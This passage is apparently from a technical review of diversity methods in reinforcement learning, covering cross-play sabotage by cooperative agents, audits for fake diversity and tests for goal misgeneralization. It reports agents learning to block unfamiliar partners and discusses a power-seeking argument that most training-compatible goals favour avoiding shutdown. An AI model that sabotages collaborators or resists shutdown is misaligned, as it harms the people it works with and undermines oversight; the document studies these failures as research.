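In a game called STORM, two players collect red or green coins and score when their coins match. RPG led one agent to prefer red and the other green. When the two played together in cross-play, they first collected different colours, then adapted to the mismatch and still scored some points. CoMeDi's cross-play score dropped to zero. Lauffer and colleagues then added a corner where both players lose 0.1 points for each time step either one stands in it. In cross-play, CoMeDi's agents learned to run up a large negative score, while RPG's agents avoided the corner.

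They also compared sets of two agents in the Cramped Room kitchen.

| Method | Self-play reward | Cross-play reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-play minimisation, no repair | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| RPG | 240 | 240 |

RPG found no diversity by the usual measure, but videos show that the other methods' agents stood in front of the plate dispenser to stop an unfamiliar partner from finishing a dish. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that this kitchen has very little real diversity to find.

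That conclusion may be too strong. Another experiment in the same kitchen used RPG to find a partner that an ordinary self-play agent couldn't handle. The self-play agent expected both chefs to circle clockwise. A partner that circled counterclockwise cut the reward from 240 to 4.6 without deliberately blocking anything. So two sensible conventions can clash badly there if the agents can't adapt. RPG's agents spend a small part of their training playing with one another for the normal reward, which may have taught them to adapt.

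This makes other results from the kitchen hard to interpret. Loo and colleagues' Overcooked agents served 10.2 dishes there in self-play and 0.4 in cross-play. The researchers took this wide gap as a sign of diversity, but it could reflect clashing routes, sabotage or both, and they counted sabotage only in the particle game.

RPG has not been proven to converge to policies that meet the best-response condition. In Lauffer and colleagues' experiments, it took about three times as long as the same method without manipulators. It also needed large batches of data, because estimates of how a manipulator affects another agent's learning are noisy. The Hanabi tests used three or four colours instead of five.

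### Good behaviour in every state

The best-response condition also leaves a gap, because it doesn't restrict what a policy does in states that its chosen partner never reaches. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot chef that cooks well in a narrow kitchen, but stops and blocks the kitchen for the rest of the episode if anyone comes too close even once. A partner who keeps clear gets a perfect result, and the robot can be a best response to that partner.

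The robot might stop because its designers put safety first, or because training rewarded it for failing with unfamiliar partners. Wang and colleagues therefore treat sabotage as a property of the training objective rather than the behaviour. An objective encourages sabotage if a policy can raise its score by making it impossible for any partner to get good results from states that come up in cross-play.

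ROTATE trains an agent to cooperate with strangers by repeatedly generating teammates it plays badly with. ROTATE also rewards each teammate for how well its best possible partner could do from the states that come up in both self-play and cross-play. A teammate can follow an unfamiliar convention, but it loses reward if it makes the game unwinnable.

Wang and colleagues tested this in a five-step game where each player chooses one of two cooperative actions or a sabotage action, which costs a point and ends the game. When the objective covered only whole games played from the start, teammates chose sabotage with a probability near 1 in over a third of the 341 states that players can reach before the game ends. With ROTATE, the probability was near zero in all 341 states.

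ROTATE requires restarting games from intermediate states or switching partners partway through, as mixed-play does. Its guarantee applies to an average over the visited states, so a teammate could still behave badly in a few rare ones.

### What cross-play misses

Even without sabotage, minimising cross-play can miss good conventions. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (Rahman, Cui and Stone, 2023) uses a game in which two players each walk to one of four corners and receive the score in the table.

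| | Corner A | Corner B | Corner C | Corner D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corner A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Corner B | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Corner C | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Corner D | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

Meeting at any of the four corners is a sensible convention, because the best reply to a partner who goes to a corner is to go there too. Suppose a method trains four teams to maximize their total self-play score minus α times their total cross-play score, counting each pair of teams in both orders. One team per corner gives a self-play total of 36 and a cross-play total of 48. Two teams at corner A and two at corner B give 40 for each total. The set with duplicates has more self-play and less cross-play, so it scores higher for every positive α.

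Rahman and colleagues replace the fixed weight with a constraint that each player must do at least slightly better with its own partner than with a partner from any other team. Duplicates break this rule, but all four corners satisfy it, since 10 and 8 are both more than 6. In their experiments, this method found all four conventions, but two methods with fixed weights didn't.

Cross-play measures whether conventions are compatible, which isn't quite the same as whether they differ. A low score can also come from brittleness. Cui and colleagues note that some policies fail at the slightest departure from what they saw in training, whatever their strategy. An agent that can adapt to any partner gets high scores even if its preferred way of playing is new.

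Researchers haven't settled on it as the standard measure. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) trains CoMeDi as one of its comparison methods but measures the diversity of each method's partners by the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their actions.

Researchers also disagree about whether to remove saboteurs at all. Rahman and colleagues leave them in because a real teammate might behave that way. Wang and colleagues reply that people rarely meet such teammates, and that an agent learns little from a partner if every action leads to a low score. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that too much cooperation can also be a problem. In one Overcooked kitchen, agents coped best with unfamiliar partners when the reward for competent teammates was moderate, though a stronger reward worked better in a simpler food-gathering game.

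## Checking whether a set of policies is really diverse

A degenerate set of policies can score as high as a set of real strategies on the diversity measure used in training, so a user can't distinguish the two by that score. The user needs a measurement that training did not reward and a baseline to compare it with.

Some evaluations measure the same variation that training rewarded. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) trains a four-legged robot with three classifiers. One receives the robot's velocity, another the direction of gravity relative to its body, and the third its joint positions and speeds. To evaluate the skills, the researchers divided the range of each velocity and gravity reading into 50 bins and counted the share of bins the robot visited. Their method improved this coverage by 18.3% over the best alternative. But two of the classifiers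 had already rewarded the robot for varying those readings, so the result mostly confirms that the optimisation worked.

### A high score for repeating one pass

In the football comparison described earlier, four policies from ordinary training runs kept passing to the same player, yet they had a higher state entropy (0.0397) than four SIPO policies with distinct passing patterns (0.0378). Fu and colleagues call this "fake diversity".

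The estimate pools the states that all the policies visit and measures how far each state is from its 12 nearest neighbours. The comparison came from the counterattack scenario, where players pass to others standing close by, so a pass hardly changes these distances.

The result also held on average over all runs. Ordinary training had a state entropy of 0.039 in the counterattack, the highest of the five methods with a score, while SIPO's two versions had 0.037 and 0.031.

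None of these policies was trained to maximise state entropy, so optimising for the metric did not cause this failure. The metric wasn't sensitive to the differences the researchers cared about. A metric can therefore be inadequate even when it is kept out of training.

### Counting passing routes

To count passing routes instead, Fu and colleagues find each policy's route as follows:

1. Record the positions of the ball and the players in an episode that the team wins.
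2. At each time step, note which teammate is nearest to the ball.
3. Discard time steps in which that teammate is more than 0.03 away in the game's units, because the ball is then usually travelling between players.
4. Remove consecutive repeats, so that 7, 7, 7, 9, 9, 10 becomes 7, 9, 10.

Two policies count as the same if their sequences are identical. The game also reports which player has the ball, but the replays showed that this information was very inaccurate. *Offline Learning of Controllable Diverse Behaviors* (2025) similarly compares the sequences of checkpoints that agents pass in mazes.

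Fu and colleagues can be criticised for choosing the new metric after seeing the behaviour it had to distinguish. Researchers who can change the metric until it matches their impressions may end up with one that favours their own method. However, Fu and colleagues explain why they changed the metric and publish the old scores, so readers can check how much the switch changes the results.

The ranking of methods depends heavily on how diversity is measured. The Wasserstein version of SIPO ranks first by state entropy with three attackers and from the corner kick, but last in the counterattack. The kernel version ties for last by state entropy in the first two scenarios and comes second in the counterattack. When diversity is measured by passing routes, no other method beats either version in any scenario. The new passing-route metric seems more sensible, but applying it unchanged to a new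 scenario would give better evidence.

Counting passing routes also misses some differences between policies, such as where a player shoots from and whether a teammate draws a defender away. It can overstate diversity too, because one pointless extra pass creates a new route.

### The random-seed baseline

A count of strategies should also be compared with a baseline of ordinary training runs, which already differ by chance. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained ten policies on each of 18 simulated control tasks. The standard algorithms reached high returns, but the KL divergence between their policies was very large. From the same starting position, one running robot began with a small hop, another walked, and another made a medium hop followed by a larger jump. Without a baseline, researchers could wrongly attribute differences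 like these to a diversity method.

The table shows how many distinct passing routes Fu and colleagues found in sets of four football policies, averaged over three repetitions.

| Method | Three attackers | Counterattack | Corner kick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIPO, Wasserstein | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| SIPO, kernel | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Ordinary training, different seeds | 2.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| DIPG | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
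| RSPO | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| SMERL | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Besides beating SMERL, ordinary training beat RSPO in two of the three scenarios. Ordinary training tied with DIPG in one scenario and beat it in another. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that training with different random seeds is a strong baseline when the set of policies is small.

Some of the gaps are too small to interpret. With three attackers, the averages for SIPO and ordinary training differ by 0.33, which is the effect of one extra route in one of the three repetitions. A reviewer of the DvD paper by Parker-Holder and colleagues doubted a significance test because it used only seven seeds, and these averages use three.

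Methods can differ more with ten policies, and both versions of SIPO found more routes than DIPG, which found 3.7. But Fu and colleagues ran this test only with three attackers and report no result for ten ordinary training runs, so it's unclear how many of SIPO's routes required diversity training.

The *NHL26* case study in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* suggests that ordinary training could find fewer distinct strategies than a diversity method when the set is larger. In 20 ordinary training runs, an agent learned to score against the game's goalie. Nine runs ended with a snapshot from the left and eleven with a backhand shot from the right. The paper's diversity method, RAID, trains agents one after another and gives no reward for a strategy that resembles an earlier one, meaning the same type of shot from within two metres of the earlier shot. The paper reports that RAID found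 the same two strategies and eight more.

If ordinary runs find the two strategies with probabilities of 45% and 55%, a set of four runs will include both about 87% of the time. That is a good result for four runs, but once both strategies are found, sixteen more runs add no new ones. Football may have more strategies that ordinary training can reach, so the effect there could be smaller.

### An audit in order

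The table lists eight tests for a set of policies. The early ones need little more than extra episodes and a fair baseline, while the later ones require changes to the game or a person's time. "Published" means researchers have used the test to expose the problem. "Reasoning" means the test follows from how the failure works, without an experiment showing that the test catches the failure.

| Test | What it can catch | Support |
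| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure every policy's return over many episodes | Useless policies and lucky results | Published |
| Use a metric that training did not reward | Gaming of the training measure | Published |
| Compare with ordinary training runs | Differences that arise by chance | Published |
| Replace actions with equivalent ones | Action jitter | Reasoning |
| Randomise suspected nuisance features | Irrelevant variation | Reasoning |
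| Replay with altered physics or in another simulator | Environment exploits | Reasoning |
| Swap partners | Sabotage and missing roles | Published |
| Watch episodes | Problems that nobody thought to measure | Published, but informal |

### Returns, one policy at a time

An average return can hide a useless policy. In the counterattack scenario, the four policies from SIPO's Wasserstein version won 48%, 44%, 55% and 17% of their games, for an average of 41%. The weakest policy can still add a passing route, because the route comes from a game the team won.

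Returns also affect which comparisons are worth making. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Similar Diversity via Population Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the difference between a beginner and a master is of little interest. They therefore divide the range of returns into ten intervals, measure diversity within each and add up the results. On a simulated humanoid, the method QD-PG scored 1.78 and the method EDO-CS scored 1.56. When Wu and colleagues counted only policies above 60% of the best return, QD-PG scored 0.40 and EDO-CS scored 0.62, so QD-PG's higher total came from its weaker policies.

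Testing each policy for one episode isn't enough if results vary. The hopping robot, for example, probably entered a MAP-Elites archive through one lucky episode. In *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, Flageat and Cully (2023) replay every stored policy 512 times, take the median return and behaviour, and sort the policies into a new grid. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues, 2023) calls the uncorrected grids "illusory" archives. *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also reports how much coverage a collection loses after this correction. The replays have to stay separate from training, and *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022) specifies that the algorithms cannot use them for optimisation.

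An average or median can misrepresent a policy that has two distinct behaviours. One RAID agent shot from either of two places, depending on where it started. About a third of its shots were more than two metres from their average position, so later agents could still earn rewards for copying those shots. The paper suggests clustering a policy's shots instead.

### Held-out metrics and behaviour descriptors

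Fu and colleagues compared humanoids by their joint forces, which they kept out of the inputs to the diversity measures. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* measures how much ground the skills cover, counting only the area where later tasks place their goals, and then tests whether the skills help an agent reach those goals. The test on later tasks is more independent because many skill-discovery methods reward something close to coverage.

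RAID also has some independent support, because six of the strategies from its first run matched exploits that human playtesters had already found. Counting its strategies proves little, since they differ in shot type or position by design.

Randomness is a poor substitute for a diversity metric, because making an agent's actions more random doesn't guarantee meaningful diversity (*Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

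Wu and colleagues let the user specify which differences matter by choosing behaviour descriptors, which are numbers computed from a whole episode. Their example is a user who wants a robot to walk in different ways but doesn't care whether its hand gestures differ. For *Ms. Pac-Man*, they used two descriptors for the directions an agent prefers. Their method learned visibly different styles, including agents that kept moving in one direction and used the shortcuts between the left and right sides of the maze.

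Wu and colleagues use the same descriptors for training and evaluation. This is reasonable if the descriptors are exactly what the user wants, because then there is no proxy to exploit, but they are often only a rough guide to it. One of their Atari descriptors counts how often an agent changes its action, so switching between two actions with the same effect would count as a different style of play.

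A descriptor can also leave out behavior nobody expected. The *NHL26* researchers used feedback from the game's developers to describe each strategy by the type and position of the shot. Their agents then found ways to score without shooting, which the software initially failed to record. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that users may find descriptors hard to write, and that specifying how similar two episodes are may be easier.

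Whichever metric a user chooses, it's better to look at the distance between every pair of policies than at the average distance alone. Suppose a set contains three identical policies and a fourth that is 2 units away from them. The six distances are 0, 0, 0, 2, 2 and 2, so the average is 1. Four policies that are all 1 unit apart have the same average.

In *System Neural Diversity*, Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2025) propose measuring the diversity of a robot team by the average Wasserstein distance between the robots' action probabilities. They warn that reducing behaviour to one number inevitably loses a lot of information. They compute the distances only from observations collected while the robots perform the task, because a policy may behave arbitrarily in unfamiliar situations.

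### Changing what shouldn't matter

To check for action jitter, a user can replace some of a policy's actions with supposedly equivalent ones and see whether anything else changes. In the cart example, replacing every press of button B with A makes the two policies identical without changing the cart's position at any step. In football, the user could make the idle player stand still. If the passing route and win rate stay the same, that player's actions were probably not part of the strategy.

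A simpler check is to measure actions and outcomes separately. *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) does this for driving scenarios, with one score for the number of different action sequences and another for how far apart the resulting movements are. If the first score is high and the second is low, jitter probably explains the differences in actions.

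These checks cover only the situations the user tests. For example, two hints in Hanabi may have the same effect on a familiar partner but different effects on an unfamiliar one, so testing only with familiar partners would miss the difference.

Randomising a nuisance feature, such as a lamp, during new episodes shows whether a policy's behaviour depends on it. Setting the feature to the same value in all the recorded states and recomputing the diversity score shows how much of the score came from it. For example, two robots whose leg angles differ by 0.3 radians and whose arm angles differ by 3 radians are about 3.01 apart in Euclidean distance. With the arm angle fixed, they are 0.3 apart, so nearly all the distance came from the arm. The user still has to decide whether the arm matters, because removing a relevant feature would also lower the score.

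To look for exploits, the user can replay the policies in another simulator, or in the same one with slightly different friction or smaller time steps. A policy that relies on a hole in a wall should fail if the other simulator has no hole. But policies that use no exploit can fail too. The *NHL26* researchers warn that a slight change in the goalie's behaviour can make a trained agent fail even if the exploit still exists, so human testers have to try the strategy themselves. The user could make the test fairer by comparing each policy's loss of return with the loss for ordinary policies and investigating those that lose much more.

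Training again after a fix isn't conclusive evidence that the fix worked. Two RAID runs on the same version of the game found partly different strategies, so an exploit could be missing from the run after the fix by chance.

### Swapping partners

In cooperative games, the user should test policies with partners from outside the set and look at the worst result as well as the average. Teiletche and colleagues tested with scripted partners, which they specified in advance and did not show to the language models that generated the training partners.

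This test can show that a population lacks an important role. In Overcooked, partners from ordinary self-play mostly fetched onions. An agent trained with them put no onions in the pot when it played with the scripted partners, even when those partners needed it to.

Teiletche and colleagues also varied how many of the eight partners were distinct, filling the remaining places with copies. With one or two distinct partners, every agent failed completely with at least one scripted partner. With three or more, the average worst-case score rose to as much as 39. The test therefore detected a lack of variety that the population size alone would not have shown.

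### Watching episodes

By watching replays, Fu and colleagues discovered that state entropy was misleading. A viewer can notice a strategy that no metric covers, but may also imagine differences they expect to find. Mixing in episodes from ordinary training and hiding which method produced each one could reduce this bias. Choosing the episodes at random also matters, because hand-picked clips don't show how a policy usually behaves.

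Even a careful viewer will miss behaviour that doesn't occur in the episodes they watch, such as sabotage that starts only when a stranger joins the game. A difference in what a hint means in Hanabi is hard to see, while an irrelevant difference in arm movement is obvious. Watching also takes a lot of time when a set is large or its policies vary from episode to episode.

AI models can watch some of the episodes, but their judgements need checking too. Teiletche and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to check programs against their descriptions, and 66% of the episodes passed on average. A diversity score based on the descriptions may therefore overstate how varied the play was. Gemini 3 Flash also generated the programs, so its judgements weren't fully independent.

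*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) raises a similar concern about a benchmark for diversity in text. The benchmark's labels come from a classifier with 79% accuracy, so a metric that matches them may only be matching another model's output. Teiletche and colleagues tested their agents only with artificial partners, and say a study with people is still needed.

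## When a degenerate set is mistaken for a list of alternative hypotheses

Training rewards often fit more than one goal. Shah and colleagues' agent, for example, could have learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order or to follow the other player. One way to look for such alternatives is to train ten policies to earn high returns but behave differently from one another, then see what goal each one pursues. But if the policies differ only trivially, or if some of them fail at the task, the set will mislead anyone who reads it as a list of goals.

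### Goals that fit the same training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define a training-compatible goal set. They treat a goal as a reward function, which gives every state a reward. A goal belongs to the set if it meets this condition:

> in every state the agent visited in training, the action the trained agent takes has the highest expected reward under that goal

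Their example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles such as monsters, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. If the coin is always at the right-hand end in training, "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" require the same actions, so both goals are in the set. They lead to different behaviour only when the coin is elsewhere.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) similarly defines two goals as ambiguous if they have exactly the same optimal policies in every training situation. Suppose a second goal is ambiguous with the intended one but leads to very bad results in some other situation. The paper proves that if training can return any capable agent that behaves optimally in training, it can return one that pursues the second goal. The proof doesn't show how likely this is.

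The training-compatible set is usually enormous, because the rewards of unvisited states can vary almost freely. Krakovna and Kramar note that swapping rewards among those states doesn't change the rewards the agent received in training. But if an unvisited state is easy to reach, a large enough reward there would make a detour worthwhile, and the agent's actual behaviour would no longer be optimal. Nobody could list every goal in the set, so a useful list would contain a few that lead to different behaviour in situations the user cares about.

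### Ten policies, one goal

Suppose someone trains ten CoinRun policies with a near-optimality constraint and a reward for visiting different states. For example, one policy stays on the ground, another uses the highest platforms, a third jumps constantly, and a fourth waits for monsters to pass. All ten reach the coin in nearly every training level, and every pair is further apart than two ordinary training runs, so the set scores very well on diversity.

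If the coin is moved to a ledge in the middle of the level, all ten policies run past it to the end. They amount to one hypothesis about what the agent might have learned. No policy in the set seeks the coin, even though that goal fits the training rewards perfectly and is the one the designer intended.

Counting coins might not reveal this, because an agent can pick them up by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a policy that always moves right and sometimes jumps. It got the coin in 55.5% of levels with randomly placed coins. In the example, the policy on the high platforms might collect more coins than the one on the ground just because of its route. A better test would put the coin away from all ten routes, or check whether a policy turns back for a coin it has missed.

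The number of hypotheses in the set also depends on the test. An agent that runs to the end of the level could be trying to move right or to reach the wall at the end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) separated these goals by letting the agent walk through the wall. The agent kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. The ten policies that looked alike when the coin moved might still differ on this second test.

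### How each failure misleads

Action jitter and tiny or irrelevant differences between states inflate the number of apparent hypotheses. If ten policies all run to the end of a game level and differ only in when they make an unnecessary jump, a careless reader will count ten hypotheses instead of one.

A policy with a very low return doesn't fit the training rewards. One that stays at the start of the level might suggest the goal "avoid monsters", but an agent with that goal would have missed every reward in training. A return floor excludes this policy, but a loose floor can admit one whose mismatch with the rewards is less obvious. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove that a policy can pursue the wrong goal and still come within ε of the best return if the levels that distinguish that goal from the right one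 make up at most a fraction ε of training. Suppose the best return is 1 and the coin is away from the end in 5% of training levels. A policy that ignores the coin loses at most 0.05, so it passes a 90% floor even though those levels are direct evidence against its goal.

Whether that policy belongs on the list depends on what the list is for. The policy's goal conflicts with the training rewards, but imperfect training might still produce it.

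Exploits are harder to classify because some are real alternative hypotheses. The *Q\*bert* agent that found a way to score endless points fits its training rewards better than any ordinary player, and "trigger the bug" is a reasonable hypothesis about what it learned. The hypothesis would gain support if the agent kept repeating the old moves after someone fixed the bug. If it went back to playing normally, a more general goal, such as a high score, would be more likely. In other cases, the fix removes the alternative. For example, two policies that differ only because one takes a shortcut through a hole in a wall may behave alike once someone closes the hole.

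Sabotage looks like an incompatible strategy. A team of chefs that fails with strangers may seem to have learned a new convention, even if it cooks exactly like the other teams. The policy "cooperate only with your usual partner" fits the task rewards, since self-play never includes a stranger. But the agents learned it from the diversity reward, so it is poor evidence of what ordinary training would teach.

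### False coverage and false ambiguity

These failures lead to two errors, called false coverage and false ambiguity here, though neither is an established term. False coverage means believing that a set includes every possibility when it doesn't. False ambiguity means believing that training left open a question that it had settled.

In the CoinRun example, false coverage would mean seeing ten "different" policies run past a moved coin and concluding that no agent with this training would go for it. The error matters most when someone treats the set of policies as a sample. Krakovna and Kramar consider an agent that could shut itself down in a new situation, and assume that its goal is a random draw from the set of training-compatible goals. Under several simplifying assumptions, at least n/(n + 1) of these goals favour avoiding shutdown, where n is the number of states the agent could reach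 and keep returning to. With n = 9, that is 90%. Training ten diverse policies and counting how many avoid shutdown would be a poor check of this figure if they all had the same goal, because they would be more like one draw than ten.

A set can also miss a goal because training rarely produces it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained 512 agents to reach a white line in a small maze, changing only the random seed. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. At that rate, ten ordinary training runs would include such an agent about 2% of the time.

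False ambiguity comes mainly from low-return policies and loose return floors. A user who finds a policy that ignores the coin may think the rewards never distinguished the coin from the end of the level, even if they did in 5% of levels. The user might then distrust a sound policy, or ask people for feedback when the answer was already in the training data. Jitter can have a similar effect if someone mistakes ten versions of one goal for ten different goals.

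### The case against filtering out trivial differences

Discarding policies that seem to differ only trivially can remove a real alternative hypothesis about the goal. A policy that seeks the coin and one that seeks the end of the level can take exactly the same actions in every training level. A measure based on the states they visit, or on their actions in those states, puts them at distance zero, so a minimum-distance rule would reject the second policy as a duplicate. The two goals lead to different actions only in states that neither policy visits in training, and a careful diversity measure leaves out differences in those states.

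So the fixes for jitter and idle moments can remove the policies that someone looking for alternative goals wants to keep. The table lists the possible cases.

| | Same behaviour in new situations | Different behaviour in new situations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Same behaviour in training** | Two copies of one policy | One policy seeks the coin and the other seeks the end, by the same route |
| **Different behaviour in training** | Both policies seek the end, one along the ground and one over the platforms | One policy takes the ground to the coin and the other takes the platforms to the end |

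Someone looking for alternative hypotheses wants pairs of policies with different goals (the right-hand column). Diversity pressure on training behaviour rewards pairs that behave differently in training (the bottom row), even if they have the same goal. It does not reward the pair that behaves the same in training but has different goals (top right), and a filter that compares training behaviour would discard one of that pair's two policies.

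In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) found policies of this top-right kind. They trained 100 networks to imitate an optimal policy for a simulated taxi, changing only the random seed. They then worked out every state each network could reach and showed that 82 of the networks behaved identically and always completed five jobs. They tested five of these 82 on longer tasks. With seven jobs, one always succeeded, one succeeded 94% of the time, one succeeded 18% of the time, and two never succeeded. A filter that removed policies with identical training behaviour would have kept only one of the 82.

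This is strong evidence that identical training behaviour can hide important differences, but the taxis differed in competence, not in their goals. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *You Are What You Eat* that two networks can perform equally well in training but compute their outputs in different ways, and so generalise differently. They conclude that standard testing can't provide enough assurance that widely deployed, generally intelligent systems are safe.

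Even jitter can matter in a new situation. If button B in the cart example stops working, the cart still moves under a policy that always presses A but not under one that always presses B. The two policies have learned different rules, although nobody would say they have different goals.

Keeping every difference in unvisited states isn't practical either. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, point out that a flexible enough classifier can fit its training data and still give any labels to new data. With two classes, 20 new images can be labeled in 2²⁰ ways, or about a million. A policy has the same freedom in states it has never visited, and most of the possible differences would be arbitrary. The user therefore has to choose new situations in which a difference would be meaningful, and compare the policies there.

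### Tests that separate goals

Langosco and colleagues tested an agent in CoinRun by moving the coin. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It did this much less often when they had put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels. In another test, an agent that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggests that it had learned the colour and not the shape.

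That may be too simple. Ramanauskas and Şimşek repeated the experiment in a simpler maze with 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Most preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many chose the line and others chose the gem, and most still navigated well. The agents receive an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow shows up in both red and green. Agents that had learned to find the yellow line through the green channel seem to have gone for the green line for that reason, so their apparent preference for shape was mostly another preference for colour. This explanation fits the data fairly well, though it doesn't account for some agents' choices.

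They also measured how many steps each agent took to reach an object. A trained agent took about 4 and a random one about 96, so they could tell an agent with an unusual preference from one that was wandering. The taxi results show that a test of goals needs a check like this.

Agents seem to have fairly consistent preferences outside training, even when the rewards left the choice open. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to find one object, or one object and then another, and tested each on 276 pairs of objects. They fitted a score for each object to each agent's results, and the scores correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in 90% of held-out pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted after the second.

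In these mazes, shape influenced behaviour more than colour did, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, so their results don't show how much an agent's preferences depend on chance.

A different approach is to generate the competing goals and ask a person to choose. Armstrong and colleagues let their agent explore, without reward, 50 CoinRun levels where the coin had been moved. Their algorithm, ACE, compared the new images with rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two reward functions, one for getting to the end and one for getting the coin. A person could pick the right one after seeing just a picture of a high-scoring situation for each. The table shows how often each agent got the coin in 50,000 new levels.

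| Agent | Got the coin |
| --- | --- |
| Always moves right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| ACE, maximising the average of both reward functions | 65.4% |
| ACE, with the reward function a person chose | 71.7% |

This is a good example of a short list with two real alternatives. But the last agent also practised for 100,000 time steps in levels with moved coins, which the ordinary agent did not, so some of the gain may come from practice. ACE is proprietary, which makes it hard to know whether it would find the right two hypotheses in a game where nobody knew them beforehand.

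Abdel Sadek and colleagues define the levels such a test needs in general terms. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the wrong goal is also optimal for the true one. It is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the wrong goal loses more than a chosen amount of true return. In one of their mazes, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner. Levels with the cheese in the corner are non-distinguishing, and most of the others are distinguishing.

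With ordinary training, the mouse learned to go to the corner unless about 10% of levels were distinguishing. The researchers then used an adversary that picks levels with high regret, meaning a large gap between the best possible return and the agent's return. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret in distinguishing levels, where the cheese is not in the corner, so the adversary picks them more often. Every version of this method learned the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The strongest version, which could edit levels and was given the best possible return, was robust in all three test environments even at 0.001%. When the same adversary had to estimate that return, it did worse than ordinary training in a game with keys and chests, where the best return is hard to estimate.

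This approach aims to settle the question through training, which is better than listing the alternatives when it's possible. It requires a correct reward in the levels that distinguish the alternatives, so it doesn't help a designer who hasn't decided what the agent should do there. An auditor could perhaps adapt the adversary to look for levels where two policies in a set get different outcomes, but the experiments didn't test this.

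If a policy is simple enough, the user may be able to read its goal directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains decision trees as policies. In its case study, the target is always in the top right corner during training, and the paper argues that inspecting the tree reveals the problem without a special test. Inspecting a large network that takes images as input would be much harder.

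### Looking for disagreement on new data

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train classifiers to disagree about new data. Suppose every cow in the training images stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier could learn to recognise the animal or the background. Their method, DivDis, works as follows:

1. Train several classifiers to label the training images correctly.
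2. At the same time, give them new images without labels, and train them to make predictions that are statistically independent of one another.
3. Ask a person to label a few of the new images on which the classifiers disagree most, and keep the classifier that gets the most right.

Step 2 requires independence because maximizing disagreement has a degenerate solution. A classifier and its exact opposite disagree on every new image but use the same features.

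Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds. The training images always showed waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. DivDis scored 82.4%, while two independently trained classifiers scored 34.8%. Adding step 3 to the independent classifiers raised their score only to 36.0%, presumably because neither had learned to recognise the birds. Different random seeds were enough to reveal alternatives in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze, but not with these photographs.

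DivDis has some protection against false ambiguity. Lee and colleagues note that it won't produce a diverse set if only one function fits the training data. But with a flexible network, many functions nearly always fit, including arbitrary ones.

False coverage is a bigger problem. Benoit and colleagues prove that classifiers can fit the training data, differ greatly and still all be wrong. Given two new images, one classifier could label only the first correctly, another only the second, and a third neither. No two of them agree on more than one image. The same construction gives 1,999 classifiers for 1,000 images in two classes, where no two agree on more than half the images and none labels more than half of them correctly.

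In their experiments, using more classifiers didn't help. On the bird photographs, a related method called D-BAT scored 57.1% with two, three, four or five classifiers. The choice of network and pretraining method mattered much more, and using the second-best option instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. Accuracy also depended on how often the misleading cue was right in the new images. In a simpler image task, DivDis worked best when the cue was right half the time, and D-BAT when it was always wrong. Moving away from the best setting lowered accuracy by up to 30 points.

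A version for reinforcement learning would require policies to earn a high return in training and to reach different outcomes in new levels. This would reward the coin-seeker and the end-seeker for being different even if they behaved identically in training. But someone would have to think of moving the coin, just as someone has to choose the features for an ordinary diversity measure. The policies could also meet the requirement by failing in different ways in the new levels, so the method would need to check that they are competent there.

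Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no earlier work that applied this approach to reinforcement learning. Kumar and colleagues' 2020 method is similar, but its policies are different ways of achieving one goal, and the changed environment still provides a reward for choosing among them.

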